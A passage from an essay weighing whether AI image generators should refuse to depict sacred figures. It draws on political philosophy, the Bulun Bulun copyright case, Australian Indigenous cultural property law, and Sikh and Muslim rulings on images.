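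Andrew March, a political theorist, replied in *Speech and the Sacred* (2012). He denies that secular liberals treat religion only as freely chosen belief. He also denies that the unchosen, habitual side of religious life is a problem for defenders of speech that violates the sacred. In his view, liberals should worry about speech directed at social groups but still distinguish religious people from the things they are attached to.

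In a post on The Immanent Frame, a blog about religion and secularism, March had already questioned whether secular Europeans failed to understand this sort of injury. In November 2010 Emdadur Choudhury, a British Muslim, burned large model poppies during the two-minute silence for the war dead. A witness whose grandfather had served in the Second World War said that he "felt sick inside", and the court fined Choudhury £50. March saw little difference between the injury the judge described and the one Mahmood described. So he thought her side still had to explain why an injury that everybody understands should create a general duty of restraint, when religious people often want to say wounding things themselves.

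March has the stronger argument on whether there is a general duty. A strong attachment alone can't give a person control over what everyone else draws, or patriots would control how the poppy is depicted. But his distinction between people and their attachments is hard to apply to hostile pictures. Modood pointed out that a cartoon of Moses as a crooked financier would be an attack on Jews, and the same reasoning applies to the picture of Muhammad with a bomb. March can accept this, since such speech targets a group.

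March also leaves room for restraint that no rule requires. He thinks people owe more care to those they have a relationship with, and that a novelist, a teacher, a minister and a guest each have different duties when they speak. He also thinks place matters, so words deep in a long novel are less aggressive than the same words sprayed on a wall in a Muslim neighbourhood. He was not writing about image generators, and a company that draws for strangers on request fits none of his roles well and is probably most like a printing company.

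### Printers and dominant suppliers

A printer or newspaper that turns down a piece of work has not censored it, because it can be published elsewhere. Dworkin defended ridicule, but he thought British and American papers were right on balance not to reprint the Danish cartoons. Reprinting them would probably have led to deaths and caused Muslims real pain, and anyone curious could find them online. He saw no inconsistency, because one person's right to publish something doesn't oblige anyone else to publish it.

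A person's right to make a sacred image does not determine whether xAI or Google should make one for them. A company can think Loomer would do no wrong by drawing Muhammad herself and still decline to draw him for her.

British law distinguishes between refusing to produce a message and refusing a customer because of who they are. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled for a Belfast bakery that had refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage, because the owners objected to the message and would have refused it to any customer. A blanket refusal to depict Muhammad would likewise apply to every customer. Following the elders' rule on the Wandjina would mean refusing some customers because of their ancestry, which a company's lawyers might find much harder to defend.

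The printer comparison works only if there are other printers. If a handful of firms supplied most image-making and all of them refused the same subject, users would face something close to a ban that no legislature had passed. Likewise, Dworkin excused the newspapers partly because the cartoons were easy to find elsewhere. People refused by every large company could still draw by hand, hire an artist or run an open model on their own computer. Those options are less useful to someone who can't draw, can't afford an artist and doesn't know what an open model is. Some of those people will be believers who want the picture for devotion.

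A supplier therefore needs better reasons to refuse as its market share grows. A small Catholic image service could decline to draw an unapproved icon simply because the Church disapproves. A company that millions of people of every religion depend on should be able to give a reason that a non-member can recognise, such as serious hurt to others. A religious rule alone is not such a reason, but the argument from non-membership establishes nothing more than this against a company.

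### What scale adds

The same dominance gives the company a responsibility that no single user has. People can ignore one odd drawing of a saint. Cohen-Almagor lists frequency as one factor that makes an offence worse, and notes that a weekly Nazi march would have disturbed Skokie more than a single visit. He also quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who compared hate speech to a slow-acting poison that accumulates word by word. Waldron meant the gradual loss of a minority's equal standing, which respectful pictures don't threaten. But as pictures accumulate, they can also change what people think a holy figure looks like.

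In a National Catholic Reporter opinion piece, the writer describes searching the web for scans of Christ Pantocrator, the traditional icon of Christ as ruler of all, while preparing a lecture. AI-made pictures were among the first results. One Christ lacked several fingers. In another picture, gibberish replaced the Greek or Cyrillic text of an open Bible. Lettering matters in an icon, since the three Greek letters in Christ's halo mean "the Existing One" and identify him as God. The writer had also seen generated pictures in parish bulletins and on the covers of religious books.

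Feinberg's question about avoidability has a different answer here, because the writer was looking for authentic images and came across generated ones anyway. But this is one person's experience, and the writer opposes generative AI on several other grounds. It also isn't evidence of what children believe. A researcher could test that by showing children from a community both traditional and generated pictures, asking which are right, and repeating this some years later. Until someone does, the best evidence is historical, such as the complaint that Indian posters got Hindus used to light-skinned gods.

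Small traditions have the most to lose from free generation because generated images can more easily outnumber their own. Christians have so many painted icons that a child in an Orthodox parish will see real ones every Sunday. If each of the 120 or so artists at Mowanjum made 20 works a year, they would produce about 2,400 in total, and a hundred strangers could match that in an afternoon by generating 24 pictures each. Wandjinas are traditionally painted without mouths, but many of the generated ones might have them, and a child from one of the three peoples who paint Wandjinas could see those first when searching online.

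None of the hundred strangers does anything serious alone, so telling each of them that the elders' rule doesn't bind outsiders doesn't solve this problem. Only the company controls the total number of pictures. It could act without refusing requests, by labelling its pictures, keeping them out of search results or correcting their form. Those measures might be enough for Saint Nicholas, but they would not satisfy the Wandjina's custodians, who object to an outsider's picture even when it is accurate and clearly labelled.

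## The case for deferring to the community's rule

If a company refuses to generate an image of a Wandjina because the elders' rule forbids it, the company needs a reason to follow that rule. The reason might be that the community knows more than the company does, that the image is part of the community's intimate life, or that the community is vulnerable and the image is something like its property.

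### Expertise

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. He thought an authority was legitimate over someone if following its directives would help that person act on the reasons they already have better than deciding alone would. For example, most patients already have a reason to get well, and they will do better taking the dose their doctor orders than guessing.

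Raz also thought that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own judgement. Two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator gain nothing if each goes on weighing the arguments after the ruling. Suppose a group of icon painters would depict a saint correctly in 95 of every 100 requests, and a company's staff would do so in 70. If the staff followed the painters on 80 requests and their own judgement on the other 20, they could expect to get 90 right (0.95 × 80 + 0.70 × 20). They would do better to follow the painters every time, unless they could tell which requests the painters had got wrong.

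Linda Zagzebski extends this account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that people are justified in taking a belief from someone else if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out themselves. The other person's belief then replaces their own reasons on that question. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set their own reasons aside have no basis for recognizing when an authority says something outrageous. The danger is small when a painter explains the lettering in Christ's halo, but greater when a priest explains why a certain caste may not make images.

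Both accounts support trusting icon painters about what a correct icon looks like. A user who asks for a traditional icon of Saint Nicholas wants it to be correct, and the painters know the face and the inscription better than the user or the company does.

The Stoglav's demand that the painter fast and stay sober serves a religious aim that some people who want an image of a saint don't share. An Orthodox believer wants to venerate the saints as God wishes, and may think that the bishops know best what that requires. An atheist designing a book cover wants the saint's face to be right, but the painter's fasting doesn't help with that. Knowing how to do something also doesn't confer authority over who may do it. A mechanic knows far better than I do how to repair my car, but has no say in who repairs it.

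If accuracy is the aim, the best expert may be someone outside the community. A museum curator can know more about Byzantine painting than most bishops, but few people would say this entitles the curator to decide who may paint an icon.

The argument could extend to maker rules if it started from a reason everyone has, such as not hurting people. The Wandjina's custodians know better than any company what hurts them, so a company should believe Leah Umbagai when she says that outsiders' paintings have hurt them. But the company would then be refusing the user's request because of the hurt, and would still have to weigh that hurt against what the user loses.

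Another argument for deference is that the tradition might be right about the spirits or about God. Outsiders who take that possibility seriously must do the same for traditions that contradict one another, such as Protestants who forbid pictures of Jesus and Orthodox Christians who kiss them. Zagzebski defends religious authority on the grounds that a believer can reasonably trust what "we" believe because she trusts the community she belongs to, but this gives an outsider no reason to obey.

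Expertise doesn't depend on a community's size. The artists at Mowanjum are as authoritative about the form of a Wandjina as Orthodox painters are about the form of an icon. A large religion may be harder to consult, because its experts have had more opportunity to disagree, as Varahamihira and Nagnajit did about the length of a god's face. If a user wants a correct picture, expert advice should decide its form. But if the experts say that outsiders may not make the picture, their expertise alone gives an outsider no reason to hesitate, let alone a duty to refuse.

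### Group intimacy

A community might instead ask outsiders to stop depicting the sacred without claiming to know better. In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), the philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl try to explain why such a request carries weight even when nobody can show any harm or property right. They compare it to refusing physical contact. If someone asks not to be touched because it gives them hives, the request fails if that reason is false, but someone who just says "Please don't touch me" has only expressed a wish and owes nobody an explanation.

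Couples make many requests of the second kind. Nguyen mentions the private nicknames he and his spouse use, and a silly dance they do whenever either feels low. The couple decides whether friends may use the names or copy the dance. But the practice must be distinct from what already existed. If the dance were the Electric Slide, the couple would have no say over who performed it.

Nguyen and Strohl argue that large groups can also have intimate practices, meaning practices that embody or promote a feeling of common identity among participants, even if most of them never meet. They argue that outsiders have reason to respect the group's wishes about such a practice because it gives meaning to members' lives and because deciding who may share in it is part of how a group governs itself. Their account also explains why people object to borrowed hairstyles and rituals but rarely to borrowed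 traffic systems or farming methods, which don't give people a feeling of common identity.

This account fits the Wandjina rule much better than expertise does. The painting ties members of the three peoples to their clans and country, and the elders can admit an outsider by authorising them. Two identical pictures can therefore differ morally if only one painter had permission. The group may also open its practice to everyone. Nguyen and Strohl think it would be paternalistic to protect a couple's privacy by stopping them from publishing their own love letters. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't protect an image if the community it comes from wants to share it.

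Other religious rules fit the intimacy account less well. The Stoglav set rules for how Orthodox painters should live, but did not require outsiders to keep away from icons. As many Muslims understand it, the ban on depicting Muhammad applies to everyone, including Muslims, so an outsider who draws him is not joining a practice that Muslims reserve for themselves. A defender of the intimacy account could answer that the shared practice is reverence for the Prophet, which includes not picturing him. But then the outsider's offence is failing to share that reverence, and objecting to this is close to demanding that non-members follow the religion.

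Nguyen and Strohl claim only that intimacy gives outsiders a reason to comply with a group's request, and that other considerations can outweigh it. They think an atheist tourist does wrong by taking Communion after the priest has asked non-Catholics not to. But a comedian who makes fun of Communion may be justified, because satire can have artistic or political value. Julian Dodd, who accepts their central idea, likewise says that ignoring such a request can be wrong "at least sometimes".

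The reason to defer is stronger when the group is oppressed. A Native American tribe's request that outsiders not perform its music counts for more, they argue, than a request from Christians that a secular choir not sing "A Mighty Fortress Is Our God". Marginalised groups have had less control over their own affairs, so it matters more to leave them the control they have. The philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes argues that the reason to defer comes entirely from oppression and that intimacy adds nothing to it. He points out that the Ku Klux Klan also has intimate practices, yet nobody has any reason to respect its wishes.

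Nguyen and Strohl reply that the Klan's wishes don't count because its vileness overwhelms them. As a cleaner test, they describe a decent group that has neither suffered oppression nor gained from it, and whose members all ask outsiders not to perform a ceremonial dance that means a great deal to them. Most people would probably agree that this is some reason to refrain. But outsiders lose almost nothing by refraining in this example, so it supports only a weak reason, which a teacher's need for a picture could easily outweigh.

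The comparison with a couple also weakens as the group grows and publishes its images. Christians have sent pictures of Jesus around the world for centuries to win converts, and have printed thousands of icons on tin. A couple who had published their love letters would have little reason to complain when strangers quoted them. A religion of a billion people can still have intimate practices, such as Communion, but its best-known images are often among the least private things it has.

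### When members disagree

In 2015 the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston invited visitors to try on kimonos in front of Claude Monet's painting of his wife wearing one. The Japanese broadcaster NHK had commissioned the kimonos for an earlier exhibition in Japan. A small, multi-ethnic group protested that the event was cultural appropriation. Japanese counter-protesters then came in kimonos to defend the event, but the museum stopped letting visitors try on its kimonos.

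Nguyen and Strohl use the episode to argue against obeying every objection that comes from inside a group, because doing so gives the most restrictive members a veto over the rest. An outsider who does this takes sides in the group's internal disagreement, even if the motive is respect.

Some groups have procedures for reaching a decision. The American Medical Association can hold a vote, and some Native American tribes have governments that can speak for them. Many other groups have no such procedure, and outsiders who deal with them tend to make one of two mistakes. A cautious outsider may refuse to use a practice until the whole group gives permission, while a bold one may use it until the whole group objects. Since the whole group never does either, the outsider's starting assumption decides the matter, regardless of what the members actually want.

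Nguyen and Strohl suggest a less demanding standard, by which outsiders should treat a group as having decided when a considerable number of members express the same wish and very few dissent. Otherwise, the group's wishes are unsettled, and outsiders should respect that too, even if it makes them uncomfortable.

An image company can't stay undecided, because its system will either draw the picture or refuse. It could at least avoid the mistake of Nguyen and Strohl's imaginary Brady, a white American who reads a few blog posts by Vietnamese-Americans and tries to organise a boycott of white-owned pho restaurants. Blocking a subject after a handful of complaints would be the same mistake, and it would affect millions of users. The company still has to find out who speaks for a community, but the standard helps distinguish some cases. The three peoples who paint the Wandjina seem close to meeting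 it on outsiders' paintings. Muslims may meet it on pictures that mock the Prophet, but they disagree more about reverent ones, since some Muslims have made them.

Intimacy is therefore a stronger reason to defer to a small Indigenous community, which has the history of dispossession and the more unified voice. It is also a reason to defer to a religion with a billion members, though usually a weaker one. It does not create a duty in either case to refuse a request regardless of the user's purpose.

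### Protecting vulnerable groups

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka makes a different case for minority cultures in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people choose how to live from the options their culture makes available and meaningful. The majority can take those options away from members of a small culture by making decisions without them, so fairness may require special rights.

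Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which limit what the wider society can do to a group, from internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members can do. A law that stops outsiders from buying up Indigenous land is an external protection, while a community's punishment of people who leave its religion is an internal restriction. He thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal and reject internal restrictions that prevent members from questioning or revising their traditions.

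A rule about who may depict the sacred can be an external protection or an internal restriction. Elders who tell an illustrator from Sydney not to paint a Wandjina are seeking an external protection, while a priest who tells a Hindu that his caste may not make a sacred image is imposing an internal restriction. A company that refuses everyone because it can't verify ancestry or caste will enforce both the protection and the restriction.

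Kymlicka accepts that external protections can burden members as a side effect. If nobody may sell a community's land to outsiders, members can't easily use it as security for a loan. An image generator's refusal places a similar burden on a Worrorra artist, but a light one, since the artist can still paint by hand. The refusal is harder to defend when the tradition itself excludes the user. Someone barred from making images because of caste or sex may have no other way to get one, and by refusing, the company would be helping the authorities who barred them.

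Some images also need protection because they serve as marks of authority. Nguyen and Strohl cite Elizabeth Coleman's argument that certain images in Aboriginal paintings are insignia, like heraldic arms or an official stamp. A stamp is useful only while unauthorised people can't apply it, because forgeries make genuine stamps less valuable too. Coleman thinks uncontrolled use of such images could threaten the survival of groups that are already in danger. Her argument directly supports a rule about who may make an image, because an accurate forgery does at least as much damage as a clumsy one. It doesn't apply to most pictures of Saint Nicholas, which aren't evidence of the painter's authority.

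The argument that deference protects a community depends on how vulnerable the community is, not on how sincere or numerous its believers are. AI-generated Wandjinas could soon outnumber those by the artists at Mowanjum, but a billion Muslims are likely to remain able to pass on their own view of the Prophet however many pictures are generated. Muslims can still be a vulnerable minority in a particular country, such as Denmark. That is a reason to protect them from pictures that attack them, but a weaker reason to stop a respectful portrait.

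For a vulnerable community whose rule is aimed at outsiders, this argument comes closest to supporting a duty to refuse. Kymlicka regards fair external protections as a matter of justice, though he was writing about the duties of states, not companies. But a company controls how many pictures its system makes, and the Wandjina's custodians have few other ways to limit that number.

### The Bulun Bulun case

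In 1978 John Bulun Bulun painted *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole* with the permission of senior members of his people, the Ganalbingu of Arnhem Land in northern Australia. R & T Textiles later imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied much of the design, and had sold more than half of it by the time Bulun Bulun sued in 1996. The company admitted infringing his copyright and agreed to permanent injunctions. George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu, continued with a claim on behalf of the clan, asking the Federal Court of Australia to recognise the Ganalbingu as owners of the copyright in equity, the body of law that deals with trusts and duties of loyalty.

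The painting shows Djulibinyamurr, a waterhole where the clan's creator ancestor, a long-necked tortoise named Barnda, came out of the earth. Bulun Bulun told the court that Barnda had made the first paintings and handed them to his ancestors along with the land. Painting the waterhole was his right and his duty as one of its owners, and misusing the painting was like damaging the land. He likened the work to a title to the country, which fits Coleman's comparison with an official stamp.

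His evidence also included a rule about who may make the painting. It carries a hidden meaning, and "only an initiate knows that meaning and how to produce the artwork". The people who grant permission also control this knowledge. An image generator could reproduce the visible geese and lilies without the knowledge or the permission.

The permission needed to copy the painting depended on the scale of the copying. A publisher could probably have put it in an art book without further consultation. Mass production like R & T's needed the consent of every traditional owner, a stricter standard than the near-agreement that Nguyen and Strohl propose. An image generator that makes variations for anyone who asks seems closer to mass-producing fabric than to printing the painting in an art book.

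In September 1998 Justice von Doussa dismissed the clan's claim. Australian copyright law generally makes the author of an artwork its owner, and the judge said that people who supply an idea are joint authors only if they also contribute skill and labour to the work itself. He found no trust, because Bulun Bulun had sold the painting and kept the money, and no one suggested that this broke Ganalbingu law. The clan's lawyers also suggested that the copyright came with native title to the land, but did not press the point. The judge observed that Australian law treats owning land and owning art separately.

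But the judge did hold that Bulun Bulun owed the clan fiduciary duties, duties of loyalty like those a solicitor owes a client. The elders had let him use their ritual knowledge because they trusted him. He could sell his work for his own benefit, but he could not exploit it in ways that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable steps against anyone who infringed the copyright. Bulun Bulun had already sued R & T, so the clan needed no further remedy. If he had refused to sue, the judge said, the courts could have let the clan act against the infringer.

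These duties arose from the artist's position of trust. The judge treated Ganalbingu law as part of the facts that created that position, not as law that bound the whole country. A stranger who asks an image generator for a painting of Djulibinyamurr holds no such position. The result may infringe copyright if it copies a substantial part of Bulun Bulun's painting, but a new composition in a similar style might not.

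Outsiders can take on a duty by accepting a confidence. In *Foster v Mountford*, a 1976 case that the judge cited, Pitjantjatjara men stopped an anthropologist's book from being sold in the Northern Territory because it revealed secrets they had told him decades earlier. A company that received restricted designs from a clan on agreed terms would be in a similar position, and could owe the clan more than a company that found pictures of them on the open web.

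The case clearly supports a duty, but a narrow one. It fits a clan whose elders gave a particular artist permission. A similar relationship could exist in a large religion if a bishop entrusted a painter with a restricted design, but the religion's billion members have no such relationship with everyone who draws their saints.

### Australian law and AI

Australian law does not recognise Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, which includes art, stories, language and symbols, as a right in itself. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026) explains that existing intellectual property law protects only parts of it. The Pitjantjatjara artist Sally Scales warned that AI images drawing on Indigenous art can weaken artists' control over their work and its cultural meaning. Imitation was a problem before image generators. In 2019–20, buyers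 spent up to A$54 million on Indigenous-style art and crafts by non-Indigenous makers, according to the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body.

The government has promised a separate law. The Department of Infrastructure appointed eight people to help develop it, with the lawyer Terri Janke as chair. The department said the law would mainly aim to recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and to provide remedies that courts can enforce. Such a law could reach outsiders who owe the clan no fiduciary duty.

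Australia is not close to having a law that protects communities' knowledge. IP Australia called the law "a complex and long-term project" in a 2026 submission on cultural policy, although a 2023 study for the agency estimated that a new legal right would bring a net benefit of just over A$1 billion over 20 years. The submission proposed smaller measures in the meantime. One possibility is a database that communities would manage under their own protocols, so that outsiders could identify protected knowledge and contact its owners. An image company could use it to find out that a rule exists before its system breaks it.

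Australian politicians have moved faster on AI training. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian art "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). The government has ruled out a copyright exception that would let companies mine text and data without permission, and prefers voluntary licensing. In November a parliamentary committee on AI published its final report, which backed payment for creators whose work trains AI, according to Bansal's *AI is learning from creators' work* (2026).

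These measures would help living artists who hold copyright, but they would do less for a clan, because the artist, not the clan, controls the copyright. Bulun Bulun could have licensed his painting under the Copyright Act without the consent that Ganalbingu law required, though he would have breached his duty to the clan. A company could also train its system entirely on licensed pictures and still let anyone generate a new Wandjina.

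Professional guidance goes further than the law. In August 2026, the Australian Society of Authors told its members in Gul's *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* (2026) that following protocols is an important part of writing about Indigenous culture. Janke's *Wikimedia and GLAMs* (2026), published the same month, describes a guide to Indigenous cultural property and control of data that Wikimedia Australia produced with help from Janke's law firm. Neither document binds companies that generate images. A company that refuses to generate a Wandjina for an outsider is doing more than Australian law requires, unless the picture would infringe copyright or break another law.

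## Who speaks for a divided tradition

A company that wants to know the rule about the Wandjina can ask the artists at Mowanjum or the elders' cultural centre, and both will probably give the same answer. Larger religions are harder to consult. Sikhs have central bodies that issue orders, but these bodies have changed their positions on films, and some Sikhs accuse them of breaking their own rule. No single office issues rulings that bind all Muslims. Among Hindus, authority over images belongs to many lineages and temples, which often disagree.

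### Sikh rulings on films

The last of the ten Sikh Gurus, Guru Gobind Singh, named the scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as his successor before he died in 1708. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), an elected body in Amritsar, manages historic Sikh places of worship in Punjab and some neighbouring areas. The Akal Takht, inside the city's Golden Temple complex, is the highest seat of Sikh worldly authority. Its head, the Jathedar, issues orders with four other senior clergy. The SGPC appoints the Jathedar, so the Akal Takht is less independent than its rank suggests.

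According to The Tribune's *Akal Takht tells filmmakers not to portray Sikh Gurus till guidelines framed*, the SGPC's religious advisers prohibited portrayals of the Gurus and their families in 1934, and the SGPC passed similar resolutions in 1940, 2003, 2015 and 2022. ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction* describes the 2003 resolution as a ban on actors playing the Gurus, which a sub-committee extended to animation in 2019. Dharam Singh, who compiled an encyclopedia of Sikhism, gave ThePrint two reasons for the ban on actors: nobody who plays the Guru can be like him, and the actor will go on to play other roles. The second reason doesn't apply to animated figures, which don't go on to play other roles.

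In 2014, between those two decisions, the SGPC allowed an animated film, *Chaar Sahibzaade*, about Guru Gobind Singh's four sons. Many Sikhs criticised the SGPC's decision to buy the rights for 40 million rupees. Two years later the SGPC let the Punjab government, then led by the Akali Dal party, show the film from vans as part of a publicity campaign. In 2018 the Akal Takht banned another film, *Nanak Shah Fakir*. The following year an SGPC sub-committee allowed a third film on condition that its makers remove every reference to a character personifying the sixth Guru.

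The SGPC tightened the rule in December 2022. Its notice, *Second centenary events of martyrdom of Baba Phula Singh*, announced a complete ban on portraying the Gurus and their families in films of every kind, "till further decision". The notice gave repeated complaints from Sikh congregations as the reason and cited no scripture. Dharam Singh thought the SGPC had become overly strict, but also that it had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who objected.

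### From a YouTube video to an order on AI

On 2 May 2025 the acting Jathedar, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, met Sikh scholars and representatives in Amritsar. He told filmmakers to stop portraying the Gurus, with AI animation or otherwise, until the Akal Takht published guidelines. About two weeks later Dhruv Rathee, an Indian YouTuber with more than 28 million followers, released a 25-minute AI-animated video about Guru Gobind Singh and the warrior Banda Singh Bahadur. Rathee used it to advertise a workshop on AI tools.

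The Akal Takht, the SGPC and the Akali Dal demanded that Rathee take down his video, which used AI visuals of the Sikh Gurus, and that the government punish him, according to The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus* (2025). Rathee withdrew the video on 19 May. He said many viewers wanted to keep it, but others felt strongly that any animated depiction of the Gurus "conflicts with their beliefs".

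Some critics objected to details in the video. Amarjit Singh, a professor at Guru Nanak Dev University, told ThePrint that it put plumes reserved for the Guru on the turbans of his first five initiates, gave Sikh armies green flags, and showed the young Guru crying over his father's death. A more careful video would have avoided these objections but still broken the SGPC's rule. Amarjit Singh also wanted the SGPC to publish clear guidelines for filmmakers, a subject one of its committees had discussed in 2000, when he was a member.

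On 31 July 2025 the SGPC emailed AI companies. Moudgil (2025), in *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism*, lists the addressees as ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini, Meta, Google, Midjourney and several others. The SGPC complained of invented or garbled scripture and of distorted depictions of the Gurus, "especially altered images", and asked the companies to correct the errors and stop spreading them. As Moudgil reports them, the emails are about accuracy and do not ask the companies to refuse every picture of a Guru. The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over 'wrong' information on Gurbani* also describes a complaint about tampering with the Gurus' history and pictures.

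In October the SGPC approved a panel of academics and technical staff to study AI. The Pioneer's *SGPC sets up panel to shield Sikhi from AI* reports that the panel's remit covers both images and videos. In November the Akal Takht banned the animated film *Hind Di Chadar* four days before its scheduled release. PTC News' *Sri Akal Takht Sahib orders immediate halt to Sikh animation film* (2025) reports that a sub-committee had found theological and historical errors in the film, and that the Akal Takht told the SGPC to ask the Indian and Punjab governments to stop the release. The film's producer, Baweja Movies, had made *Chaar Sahibzaade* with the SGPC's permission eleven years earlier.

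The five clergy issued the general order on 28 December 2025. Babushahi's *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj* (2025) reports that it banned the use of AI, animation or cinematic imitation to portray the Gurus, their families, Sikh warriors and martyrs, and sacred ceremonies. The clergy also reaffirmed the SGPC's five earlier resolutions.

The next day, in Sikh Siyasat News' *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru’s and Sikh Shaheed’s*, Malkit Singh, a Sikh who wanted a stricter policy, called the decision correct but late. He complained that the SGPC itself was still showing *Chaar Sahibzaade* at village gatherings. He said the screenings pushed Sikhs towards idol worship and should stop at once. He also thought the Akal Takht should return to an older Sikh way of reaching decisions before issuing them.

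The AI panel first met in February 2026. NewsDrum's *As India prepares for AI summit, Sikhs take lead* says the panel would send a report to the SGPC's president, who would have to approve any further action. In March the Jathedar responded to an AI picture of a turbaned skeleton wearing shoes inside the Golden Temple complex, where visitors go barefoot. He said that AI was not harmful in itself and asked Sikhs to report such pictures instead of sharing them, according to PTC News' *Sri Akal Takht Sahib acting Jathedar raises concern over misuse of AI* (2026).

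By November the Jathedar was warning about invented scripture, according to a Punjabi-language report by Jagbani (2026). On 20 November the Akal Takht's secretariat denied that he had approved a film by the Bollywood figure Raj Kundra. Kundra had visited to discuss the film, and the Jathedar had given him a copy of the December order.

None of the reports on the emails or the panel mentions a reply from an AI company. Harmeet Shah Singh, a panel member who works for the charity United Sikhs in Britain, wrote in The Tribune's *Task before Sikh Panth* that "direct engagement" with companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google was now required. Talks had therefore probably not begun when he wrote. The companies may have sent private acknowledgements, but none has publicly promised the SGPC anything.

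### Still pictures and the SGPC's approval

The Sikh decisions differ in scope, and newspapers have often reported them as broader than they were.

| Date | Body | What the decision forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | SGPC's religious advisers | Portrayals of the Gurus and their families |
| 2003 | SGPC | Actors playing the Gurus |
| 2019 | SGPC sub-committee | Animated portrayals |
| December 2022 | SGPC's preaching committee | Portrayals in all kinds of films, until a further decision |
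| December 2025 | Akal Takht | Films, animated films and AI videos that imitate the Gurus, their families, early warriors and martyrs, or ceremonies |

This report's wording of the December 2025 order follows the secretariat's restatement in Punjabi Jagran (2026), which gives the order's number and does not mention still pictures. Other reports describe the bans more broadly. PTC News' *Sri Akal Takht Sahib rejects proposal for film on Sikh warrior* (2026) uses the phrase "artificial intelligence-based visual content", which would include a single picture. ThePrint's *After row over Punjabi film, SGPC announces blanket ban on portrayal* described the 2022 ban as covering all sorts of media, although the SGPC's notice mentions only films. According to News Arena India's *SGPC asks 'Hind Di Chadar' maker not to release film* (2025), the SGPC's chief secretary did go further in November 2025,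 saying that depicting the Gurus through imagination or animation was prohibited "in any form".

Sikh practice is hard to reconcile with a ban on all still pictures of the Gurus. Painters illustrated the life of Guru Nanak, the first Guru, in eighteenth-century manuscripts, and Sobha Singh's 1969 portrait of him hangs in many Sikh homes. The SGPC's museum at the Golden Temple exhibits paintings of the Gurus. The official Sikh code of conduct condemns bowing before such pictures, but this rule restricts how they are used and presupposes that they exist. During the Rathee affair, the Akali Dal's leader, Sukhbir Singh Badal, said that the code prohibits all visual representations of the Gurus, but its text does not support a claim that broad.

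In June 2026 the Akal Takht even defended such a picture. It declared Bhagwant Mann, Punjab's chief minister, an adversary of the Guru, partly over a video that it said showed him sprinkling alcohol on a photograph of a Sikh militant leader and on a "widely recognised symbolic picture of ten revered Sikh Gurus", according to The Wire (2026). Mann had told the clergy that the video was AI-generated. Two laboratories that the Akal Takht consulted found no sign that it was, though Mann's party replied that their reports did not identify the man in the video. Clergy who thought every picture of the Gurus illegitimate would not have condemned the insult in those terms, whoever the man was.

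Conventional paintings are therefore allowed, and AI videos are not. It is unclear whether a respectful new still picture from an image generator is allowed. The SGPC has objected to altered images and given its panel a remit over AI images, but nobody has published a rule. An image company that refused every still picture of a Guru would be following the chief secretary's phrase rather than the order.

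Babushahi also reports that the order bars any film on Sikh history without the SGPC's prior approval. Since the same order forbids portraying the Gurus and the early warriors, the SGPC can presumably approve only films that leave them out. The Akal Takht interprets "early" broadly. In May 2026 it refused a studio's request to make a film about Hari Singh Nalwa, a general who died in 1837, well over a century after the last Guru. The SGPC could in principle lift its own 2022 ban, but the Akal Takht's order would remain, so an AI company could not safely rely on the SGPC's permission alone.

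### Muslim scholars and images of the Prophet

The Qur'an condemns idolatry but does not explicitly forbid pictures. The prohibition comes mainly from hadith, reports of what the Prophet said and did. In one, image-makers receive the most severe punishment on the Day of Judgement. In another, the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas told a man who made pictures for a living that God would punish image-makers until they breathed life into their work, which they could never do. He advised the man to stick to trees and other things without souls. In a third, the Prophet objected to a curtain with pictures on it that his wife Aisha had hung. She cut it up to make cushions, which he used.

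These reports concern living beings in general, so they apply to a picture of an animal as much as to one of Muhammad. Jurists have disagreed about how broadly they apply. Many in the Maliki school, which predominates in North and West Africa, forbade statues but only disapproved of flat pictures. Scholars who object specifically to depicting the Prophet add that people might worship the picture, and that any portrait would misrepresent him because nobody knows what he looked like.

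Muslim painters worked within these disagreements for centuries. Smarthistory describes a copy of a Persian poem in which Muhammad, his face visible and surrounded by flames, rides into the sky on Buraq, a winged creature with a human head. The paintings in such manuscripts were not there for worship, since text surrounded them and owners held the books and read them alone. Smarthistory also blames early twentieth-century art historians for spreading the idea that Islamic art forbids figures, despite thousands of counterexamples.

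Most Sunni authorities now oppose depicting the Prophet Muhammad. In 1926 scholars at al-Azhar, the mosque and university in Cairo, objected when the Egyptian actor Youssef Wahbi planned to play him, and Wahbi gave up the role. *The Message*, a 1976 film about the beginnings of Islam, kept the Prophet off screen and silent and showed some scenes through his eyes. Al-Azhar approved the script and later withdrew its approval, while a council of Lebanese Shia scholars supported the film. Sunni scholars also disagree with one another. In 2012 a television series showed an actor as Umar, the second caliph. Al-Azhar condemned it, but Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the best-known Sunni jurists of the time, had advised on it.

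Shia rulings tend to be more permissive. Ali al-Sistani, the Iraqi grand ayatollah whom millions of Shia follow, has ruled that a depiction of the Prophet is acceptable if it is respectful and does not lower him in viewers' minds. For years, shops in Iran sold posters of Muhammad as a handsome boy in a turban. The anthropologists Pierre and Micheline Centlivres traced the design to a photograph of a Tunisian youth that a European studio had sold as a postcard a century earlier.

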